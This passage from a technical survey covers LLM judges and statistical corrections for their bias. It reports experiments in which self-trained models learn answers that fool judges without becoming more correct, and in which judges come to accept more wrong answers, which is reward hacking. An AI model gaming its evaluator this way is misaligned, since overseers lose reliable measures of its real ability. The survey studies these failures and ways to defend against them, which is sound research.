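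p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Raising the probability from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. Meeting this minimum does not guarantee improvement, since a wrong label can shift the distribution just as much as a right one.

The comparison has to be with the loop left alone. Mutual information, a common alternative, measures how much the next state depends on which input arrives. If every possible label changed the loop's state in the same way, the mutual information would be zero even though the state had changed.

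### Self-play against a judge with no answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured systematic error of this kind in Qwen3-4B, a model trained on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset, then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The procedure ran twice, with three random seeds.

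Zhou measured true accuracy with a hidden audit, in which a program compared the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected training, so the model could not adapt to it. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. In a smaller audit over five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

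If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers, where a is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.20 the gap can be at most 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by telling the model to answer without working through the problem, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the models could reason first, they were right 76–88% of the time and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The large gap therefore points to a risk on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and most models would do far better on school maths.

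Two comparisons help locate the cause. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and had it score wrong answers from before and after the first round of self-play. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers were also shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the higher acceptance rate. When exact matches with the answer key replaced the judge as the source of reward, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap barely changed.

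Other judges accepted the new errors too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| One judge from each family, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

Training against the unanimous panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. When judges share a weakness, training against all of them favours answers that exploit it.

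The effect doesn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B and five seeds. In three runs the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, while in the other two the pass rate didn't rise.

### Judges that commit to an answer first

The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%. The candidate's answer was visible throughout in both cases. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring in the psychological sense, since the judge's solution drifted towards the answer it had seen.

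The improvement occurs because a judge that commits to an independent answer, and accepts only an exact match, passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The 72% figure is far above that, so the judge's answers weren't independent.

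The judge can also solve the problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Zhou used this kind of judge as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy again stayed roughly flat, so the better judge prevented inflated scores but didn't make the model more capable.

The comparison is less controlled in the Gemma runs because the judge that saw the answer could write only 256 tokens, while the independent solver had 2,048 and could reason. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

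A judge that can't do the task gains nothing from committing first. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with hidden unit tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round became the starting point for the next. The score gave equal weight to a program's pass rate on visible tests and the verdict of Claude Opus 4.8, which judged in a standard configuration from the evaluation framework DeepEval. Hidden tests measured correctness.

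On one task, the program had to merge intervals that touch. In one run, 90 of 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, and in a second run 93 of 96 did. Many merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which don't touch, and the judge praised the line responsible. When the judge wrote its own solution first, no program in either run both scored highly and failed.

On a second task, reading durations from text, committing first increased the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed text. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's program. With only three hidden tests, though, the match could be a coincidence.

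Gozel proposes having the judge solve each task several times and running its solutions through hidden tests, a check that takes little compute. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts and solved the interval task in only one of three. The success on the interval task may therefore have been partly luck, since the judge writes its reference solution only once per run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. Under the standard configuration, it gave high scores to only four wrong programs, so the more capable model was not the safer judge for this task.

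Few evaluators use this defence by default. Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks and found none that made the judge commit first. Nine used the step-by-step instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

### RecurSE and its stopping rule

*RecurSE* seems to be a counterexample, because its judge improved without human labels in the reward. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. A copy of the judge, refreshed at every step, grades the reasoning behind those decisions from 0 to 4, and training favours attempts with higher grades.

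The format of the grades affected whether the judge's accuracy improved. When the copy also gave yes-or-no verdicts, training made both the judge and the copy give "yes" verdicts more often, which raised the reward. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while the judge's accuracy stayed at 0.73. With grades from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79.

The monitor that decides when to stop does use labels. It relies on 100 prompts whose correct verdicts people have verified, and calculates

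V = (A + 2F) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy and F is one minus the copy's average grading error, as a share of the scale. F counts double because training compares two grades at a time, and both can be wrong. The labels never affect the reward, but they determine which version of the judge the developers keep. RecurSE is therefore a loop with an oracle outside the training step, and without that oracle nobody would know when to stop.

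The results for Qwen3.5-9B show why stopping matters.

| Test | Before training | Version chosen by the monitor | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (comparing answers) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with human grades) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

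Selecting for accuracy on the monitor's own prompts would have picked the last version, which did worse than the chosen one on every other test. The monitor picked an earlier version because the copy's grades became less accurate after about step 130 of 200. The 12.9-point gain in the first row probably overstates the improvement, since the same prompts were used in choosing the version. On the other three accuracy tests, the gains were 1.6 to 3.4 points.

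The evidence for the exact stopping point is limited. V peaked at 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797, so 100 prompts are too few to distinguish versions that differ by a point or two. The pattern was also weaker in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, whose RubricBench accuracy was higher at the end of training than at the chosen version.

### Evaluators that evolve against fixed items

Fixed items can also enter the objective. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves evaluators alongside the agents they evaluate. In one version, accuracy on fixed items with trusted labels makes up three-quarters of an evaluator's score. The rest depends on how many adversarial examples the evaluator rejects from a pool that changes over time. A new pool can therefore change the score by at most 0.25, however much the agents have adapted.

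The paper acknowledges that weak or biased anchor items let the evaluators drift, and that even good ones limit them to the distinctions those items already make. Its anchor items include imperfect human grades.

*Elmes* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics for educational tasks, checks for shifts in its scoring standard without using labels. After the first round, it sets aside some questions and answers, then scores them again with each later version of the rubric. A large change in these scores suggests that the standard has shifted. The check can't show whether the original standard was right or whether a change improved it.

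A system can also overfit to a fixed oracle inside its loop. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) examines models that revise software tests over several rounds, with a single reference program defining correct behaviour. Measured against that program, the revised tests caught 10.6 and 13.4 percentage points more faults than tests written in one attempt. When the same tests were checked against a panel of other accepted programs, the differences were −0.02 and −1.5 points. On a separate set of problems, gains of about 12 points shrank to about 2. Adding one more program was enough to reveal most of the inflation.

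These cases need an audit in every round, with a signal that the loop doesn't use. An audit of only the final model can show that it is good, but not whether the last few rounds helped or an earlier version was better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews 114 self-improvement studies and records whether each one audited every round with such a signal and whether it repeated the whole loop. Zhou's study did both.

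### Where the simple theory holds and where it fails

Zhou's five-round runs look like convergence to a wrong fixed point. The pass rate levelled off near 0.9, and it was impossible to tell from the judge's scores that four answers in five were wrong. Replacing the judge with the answer key, which corresponds to λ = 1, removed the inflation.

The simple model can also show a rise and fall like the one in RecurSE. If the damped judge starts at 0.30, with a true score of 0.60 and no anchor, its next scores are 0.42, 0.52, 0.59 and 0.65, on the way to 0.90. The score is closest to the truth in the third round and then moves away from it. Stopping there gives a more accurate score than running to convergence, but an evaluator would need labels to know which round to choose.

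The theory is less accurate about the size of the judge's error, d. The residual-bias bound treats d as a fixed property of the judge, but Zhou's frozen judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at first and 89% after the system had been through one round of training. An anchor weight based on the 65% rate would be too low at 89%, so the evaluator has to measure the judge's error again on the system's latest answers.

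The oracle's weight can also matter less than the theory implies. In Gozel's interval task, visible tests supplied half of every score, so the nominal anchor weight was 0.5. Every program passed all of these tests, so they added the same amount to each score and the ranking depended only on the judge's scores. Raising the weight to 0.99 would not have changed the ranking. When a loop selects the best answer instead of averaging scores, the oracle helps only if it separates right answers from the wrong ones that the judge scores highly.

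The choice of fixed component also matters. In RecurSE, keeping the copy at its original parameters reduced the best accuracy on the monitor's prompts from 73.7% to 62.7%. A fixed grader makes the loop simpler to analyse, but it keeps making the same mistakes.

None of these experiments on judges tests the central prediction about the anchored operator, that the final error falls smoothly as the oracle's weight rises. Zhou compares a reward from the judge with a reward from the answer key, and Gozel keeps the visible tests at half of the score. Bertrand and colleagues vary the share of real data step by step, but they study image generators rather than judges.

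## Correcting a judge's average with a small labelled sample

Measuring the judge's error again after every round of training takes new labels each time, so it helps to need only a few. A small random sample of labelled answers can remove the judge's bias from an estimate of the share of a system's answers that are right. The correction estimates the bias from items that have both a verdict and a label, then subtracts it from the judge's average. Blending verdicts with labels, as the anchored operator does, keeps a share of the bias.

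Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 72% of them, but only 64% are right. The judge passes 90% of right answers (its sensitivity, q₁ = 0.9) and fails 60% of wrong ones (its specificity, q₀ = 0.6). Experts label a random 200 of the answers as the calibration sample. A typical sample has 128 right answers, of which the judge passes about 115, and 72 wrong answers, of which it passes about 29.

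An equal blend of the judge's 0.72 and the experts' 0.64 gives 0.68. More labels would make the experts' figure more precise, but the blend would still centre on 0.68. Correction gives 0.64 on average, but it changes only the average, so every wrong answer that the judge passed is still marked as a pass. It can therefore help a developer decide whether a new version of a system beats the old one, but it doesn't improve a training signal that rewards individual answers.

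### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled items and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration sample:

estimate = judge's mean on unlabelled items − (judge's mean − experts' mean on labelled items).

In the example, the corrected average is 0.72 − (0.72 − 0.64) = 0.64. The judge's bias appears in both terms and cancels, so the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is.

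Its precision depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels item by item. With n labelled items and N unlabelled ones, the variance is

Var(verdict)/N + Var(verdict − label)/n.

The first term almost vanishes with 9,800 verdicts. The second stays large because the judge and the experts disagree on about 21% of the items. The standard error is 0.032, compared with 0.034 for the 200 labels alone, so the judge improves the estimate very little. A judge with a smaller bias can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If the sensitivity were 0.8, the bias would fall from 0.08 to 0.016, but the standard error would rise to 0.037.

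A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight t:

estimate = experts' mean + t × (judge's mean on unlabelled items − judge's mean on labelled items).

At t = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and t = 1 gives plain PPI. Suppose the judge passes 76% of the calibration sample but 72% of the other items. The sample probably contains too many right answers, so the experts' mean should come down. The size of the reduction depends on how much more often an answer is right when the judge passes it than when the judge fails it. In the example, 80% of the answers that the judge passes are right, against 23% of those it fails. That difference of 0.57, adjusted slightly for sample size, gives the best weight, t = 0.56. The experts' mean therefore comes down by 0.56 × 0.04, or about 0.02, and the standard error falls to 0.029. With the best weight, PPI++ is never less precise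 than the labels alone, although in practice the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction uses the judge's error rates directly. With θ for the true share of right answers, the pass-rate formula from Vossler and colleagues' ranking result becomes

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

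Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, the formula gives (0.72 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.64.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates, and the 200 labels give only rough estimates of q₀ and q₁. The standard error is therefore 0.054, about the same as using 78 labels and no judge.

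| Method | Average result | Standard error | Labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.004 | – |
| Equal blend | 0.68 | 0.017 | – |
| Labels alone | 0.64 | 0.034 | 200 |
| PPI | 0.64 | 0.032 | 224 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 0.029 | 278 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.64 | 0.054 | 78 |

The blend's small standard error is misleading, because a typical 95% interval around the blended estimate would run from about 0.65 to 0.71 and miss the true value.

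A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers would need an accuracy of about 86% for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat labels alone here. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimated the error rates of current judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer.

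### How the estimators compare

The ranking in the table holds generally for pass-or-fail verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ also matches the best precision that any standard method can reach, as do maximum likelihood and a method that replaces each verdict with the share of right answers among labelled items with that verdict.

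The paper's simulations used 2,000 items and judges that were 60–80% accurate. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. With a judge that was 60% accurate on both right and wrong answers, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

A test on real preferences compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and the corrections used a random 10% of the votes as labels. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27–0.30 wide. Plain PPI needed widths of 0.35–0.44, and Rogan–Gladen needed 0.76–0.96, most of the possible range.

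But the textbook formula for 41 to 49 human votes, without a judge, gives intervals about 0.24–0.26 wide. The two judges had J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they probably contributed little or nothing.

When the judge gives grades instead of passing or failing answers, PPI++ is no longer always the best choice, because it treats each step up in grade as the same increase in quality. In a simulation with three grades where the steps were unequal, estimating the average quality of each grade separately gave narrower intervals, though the PPI++ intervals still covered the true average as often as they should.

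### When the labelled items differ from the rest

PPI assumes that the labelled items are a random draw from all the items. If the experts in the example label only answers that the judge passed, 80% of which are right, the judge's measured error is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and the corrected estimate is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 instead of 0.64. If the evaluator chose items with known, unequal probabilities, dividing each labelled item's contribution by its probability of selection removes the distortion. This fails when some items had no chance of selection, like the answers the judge failed in this example.

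Evaluators may also want to reuse an old calibration sample for a new system. The corrections then differ in how they respond to changes, as the table shows for the example judge.

| Change since calibration | True share | Judge alone | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| More right answers | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Specificity falls to 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

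In the second row, the new system is better but the judge's error rates are the same. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues give this result in general form. The judge overrates systems that are right less than 80% of the time and underrates better ones, so it now underrates the system by 0.02. PPI still subtracts the old bias of 0.08, which leaves its estimate further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Because J is 0.5, the difference between two systems' raw scores is also only half the true difference.

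In the third row, the judge has become more lenient towards wrong answers, which raises the pass rate by 0.036. The Rogan–Gladen correction doubles this to an error of 0.072. If the error rates vary with something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging.

Error rates are especially unlikely to stay stable in a closed loop. Zhou's frozen judge, for example, went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 89%. Suppose this judge accepted every right answer and the system's true accuracy stayed at 20%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates would then give an estimate of about 75%, and PPI with its old correction would give 39%.

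### Why reusing error rates is tempting

If an evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the variance would be that of the labels alone divided by

1 + (N/n)R²,

where R² is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example, R² is 0.286 and N/n is 49, so the divisor is 15. The standard error would fall from 0.029 to 0.009, and the 200 labels would be worth 3,000. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty in PPI++ therefore comes from having to learn the judge's errors from 200 items. Borrowing error rates from an earlier evaluation seems to offer most of this gain for free.

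*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the borrowed rates are wrong. PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because it can use another system's calibration sample without bias only when its weight t equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen correction.

In Fiedler's main test, two judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

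| Subject and judge | True difference | Judge alone | Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |

In all four rows, both the raw verdicts and the shared correction put Qwen ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The shared correction increased the error each time. In biology, the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 and 0.18) but did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed the confident error, but one resulting interval ran from −0.64 to +0.53.

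In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and one of its two intervals missed the true value. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled items, so an unlucky sample of them could explain why it overstated the lead by a similar amount with both judges.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for every system, and the difference in J between systems, before sharing a calibration sample. A clear difference is good evidence against sharing, but failing to find one doesn't make sharing safe. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still gave the wrong answer. J can also stay the same while the error rates change. If the judge in the worked example swapped its sensitivity and specificity, J would still be 0.5, but correcting with the old rates would give an estimate of 0.04 when the true share was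 0.64.

### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

A compromise is to assume only that the error rates lie within certain limits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps.

1. They use the calibration sample to calculate a range for each of the judge's two error rates. Given the labels, each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. Few labels give wide ranges and many labels give narrow ones.
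2. They then find the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates that best explain all the labels and verdicts together, with the error rates confined to their ranges.

Without the limits, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which has the same large-sample precision as PPI++. The limits keep the estimated error rates from taking implausible values when labels are scarce.

The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A second version splits the items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the chatbot answers, where the gain matched that of about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were few.

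Wrong limits introduce a bias that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes both of the judge's error rates at assumed values. With little data, slightly wrong values still give a more accurate estimate than unconstrained estimation because they reduce the variance so much. As the data grow, the variance shrinks and unconstrained estimation eventually becomes more accurate. If failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge flags good answers does the most damage, because nearly all answers are good. The analysis doesn't cover the ranges that the method uses, which come from the same labels as the final estimate.

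### Certifying a system with an uncertain judge

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need an estimate, only a decision about whether a system fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge. Let α be the highest acceptable failure rate, u the share of failures that the judge flags and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. A system exactly at the limit would then have the judge flag a share

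f + (u − f)α

of its answers. The test certifies the system only if the observed share is below this value by a safety margin. The margin reflects three sources of uncertainty: the limited number of verdicts, the estimate of u and the estimate of f.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and we have 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels that include 25 failures, with estimates of u = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The judge would flag 30% of the answers from a system exactly at the limit. With a 5% risk of certifying a bad system, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the judge may flag at most 25%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 18.8%. If u and f were known exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points, and a failure rate of 24% would be low enough to certify the system. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". No practical method closed it in their simulations or their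 tests on real data.

Feng and colleagues' test beats labels alone only when (u − f)² exceeds a threshold that depends on the failure rate and the limit. In the worked example, the judge has u = 0.6 and f = 0.1, so (u − f)² is 0.25. The threshold for a limit of 40% is about 0.68, so using this judge would make certification harder than it would be with labels alone. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the acceptable systems, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues accept this in exchange for explicit estimates of u and f, which help an evaluator choose between judges. The evaluator has to use separate labels for that choice, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration sample makes false certification more likely. The 5% risk is approximate, since the proof allows an error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes.

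### A limit on what a judge can save

The judge in the worked example turned 200 labels into the equivalent of 278. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a cleverer method couldn't do much better. They consider pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly chosen labels and any method that is unbiased without assumptions about the judge. PPI++ with the best weight is the most precise method of this kind, and it multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

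1 / (1 − R²).

For the judge in the example this is 1.4, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than 280, even with unlimited verdicts.

The second part of the proof shows that R² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels. For a frontier system that outperforms every available judge, an evaluator would still need at least half as many labels as with no judge.

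For example, suppose a system and its judge are each right 90% of the time, and the judge's only mistakes are failing right answers. The judge then fails all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. Only half of the answers it fails are wrong, so R² is 0.44 and the labelled sample is as informative as one 1.8 times its size. When a judge is as accurate as the system and makes only this kind of mistake, the multiplier is twice the system's accuracy, so it approaches 2 as that accuracy approaches 100%. If the judge's mistakes were all passing wrong answers instead, it would pass every answer and save no labels.

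High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If 90% of a system's answers are right, a judge that passes a random 90% of all answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias. But its verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is right, so R² is zero and the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels at all.

Raw verdicts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions, and its answers serve as the answer key. Systems A and B both get right every question the judge gets right, but A is 85% accurate overall and B is 90% accurate. Each correct answer to a question the judge got wrong counts as an error, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%.

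Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with leading 2024 models as judges, the multiplier was below 2 for every system except the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and often far below. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for every system, though it came close for some. So the limit of 2 often held even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system. It also holds in the worked example, where the judge agrees with the truth 79% of the time and the system is 64% accurate.

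### Stronger judges and easier tasks

The most direct way to exceed the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the maximum multiplier is 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore at best quadruple the value of the labels. This helps with the many small, cheap models that companies deploy, but not with a new model that outperforms every judge.

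However, the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it evaluates if judging is easier than answering, as it was with HealthBench's ready-made criteria. Dorner and colleagues say that easier judging or a specialised evaluator could further reduce the number of labels needed, even for frontier systems.

Judges can also report how confident they are. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B was more useful when it gave probabilities instead of verdicts. The multiplier rose slightly above 2 when it judged a system about five points less accurate than itself, but stayed below 2 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Splitting the items into groups and sampling from each can also help. But for frontier systems, adding a judge to this kind of sampling rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

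The proof also covers only unbiased methods that estimate the judge's errors separately for each system. Shen and colleagues' method allows some bias, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates assumes that those rates carry over from one system to another. Both could in principle exceed the limit, but only if their assumptions about the judge are nearly right.

Even a saving below the limit can be useful. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI++ to product search at Amazon, measuring the share of relevant products among the top four results. With 30 labelled searches, adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about the same as using 48 labelled searches without a judge. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 labelled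 searches.

Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches cost $946, but 3,000 searches gave almost the same precision. If cost is proportional to the number of searches, judging 3,000 would cost about $47 and improve precision as much as 18 more labels. The formulas predict this plateau. With 100 verdicts per label, PPI++ already achieves 99% of the variance reduction that unlimited verdicts would bring.

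Labelling is much more expensive in medicine, but having the judge grade too many answers can still cost more than the labels it replaces. At the prices in Williams and colleagues' Rwandan study, the 78 labels that the judge replaces in the worked example would cost about $715. Having the most expensive judge grade all 10,000 answers would cost about $1,200. Grading only 2,000 would cost $240 and still replace 69 labels.

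Divekar also used the method to choose between three versions of a live search system, with 100 labels and 8,400 verdicts. The judge's raw verdicts overrated all three versions and didn't distinguish between them, but the corrected estimates ranked them clearly. A live experiment with customers confirmed the ranking, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%. However, the 100 labels might have produced the same ranking without the judge.

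## Letting the oracle decide: escalation, gates and hybrid rewards

Statistical correction changes only the average score, so it doesn't help a pipeline that accepts or rejects answers one at a time. Blending changes individual scores, but an extreme judge score can still outweigh the oracle. The alternative is to use the judge and the oracle for separate tasks. For example, the judge might handle only the items it scores with high confidence, or rank only the answers that have already passed a mechanical check.

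### Setting a confidence threshold

In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. The person running the evaluation decides how often the verdicts must agree with people, say 90% of the time, and uses a few hundred human-labelled pairs to set the threshold.

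1. Run the judge on the labelled pairs and record its verdict and confidence for each one.
2. Start with a strict threshold. Among the pairs above it, count the verdicts that disagree with the human majority.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still have a 10% chance of occurring.
4. If the limit is at most 10%, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

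Suppose people have labelled 500 pairs.

| Threshold | Pairs above it | Disagreements | Upper limit on the true rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 6.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 11.5% | fail |

The evaluator would use 0.90, and the judge would decide about 40% of new pairs. At 0.85 only 9% of the verdicts disagreed with people, but a sample of 300 can't rule out a true rate above 10%. The method also needs at least 22 pairs above the strictest threshold. With fewer, even a judge that never disagreed with people would fail the test.

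The guarantee depends on the order of the search. The search makes an error only if it accepts a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above 10%. For that to happen, the first such threshold it tests must pass, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The whole search therefore has at most a 10% chance of error, however many thresholds it tries.

The guarantee applies to the judged pairs as a group, not to any particular pair. It covers only agreement with a human majority, which may be wrong, and it assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Training a system on the judge's verdicts can break that assumption, as Zhou's self-play experiments with a hidden audit showed.

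### Confidence scores and cascades

The scheme is useful only if the judge's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark, it agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this error to 9.5 points with a method they call Simulated Annotators. They showed the judge five examples labelled by one person, repeated this for five people and averaged the resulting probabilities. But the error still fell to 11.3 points when they gave the examples random labels, so most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over several prompts, not from imitating people.

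Their cascade starts with the cheap Mistral-7B, then tries GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4-turbo, with a separate threshold for each. They tested it on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, using 500 labelled pairs in each of 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs that got a verdict | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
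| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed disagreement rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold set from the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade decided almost as many pairs as GPT-4 did with the less careful threshold, and it used GPT-4 for fewer than half of its verdicts. But 44% of pairs got no verdict. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the cascade decided 79% of pairs, and the two cheaper models supplied 88% of those verdicts. These models are now old, but the procedure works with any judge.

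If people label the undecided pairs, escalation gives those items an anchor weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so no person sees the judge's confident mistakes. The threshold limits how common these mistakes are, but it can't remove a bias in the judge's confident verdicts. Dropping the undecided pairs instead creates another problem, because the remaining pairs are probably easier than the full set.

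### DIAL: human labels along the judges' directions

*DIAL* has judges compare many pairs of items and people compare a few. It fits a score for each item under each judge, along with a bonus for whichever item the judge saw first. From these scores it extracts a consensus direction (a list of scores that reflects what the judges have in common) and a few directions along which they disagree. The human comparisons then determine how much each direction counts.

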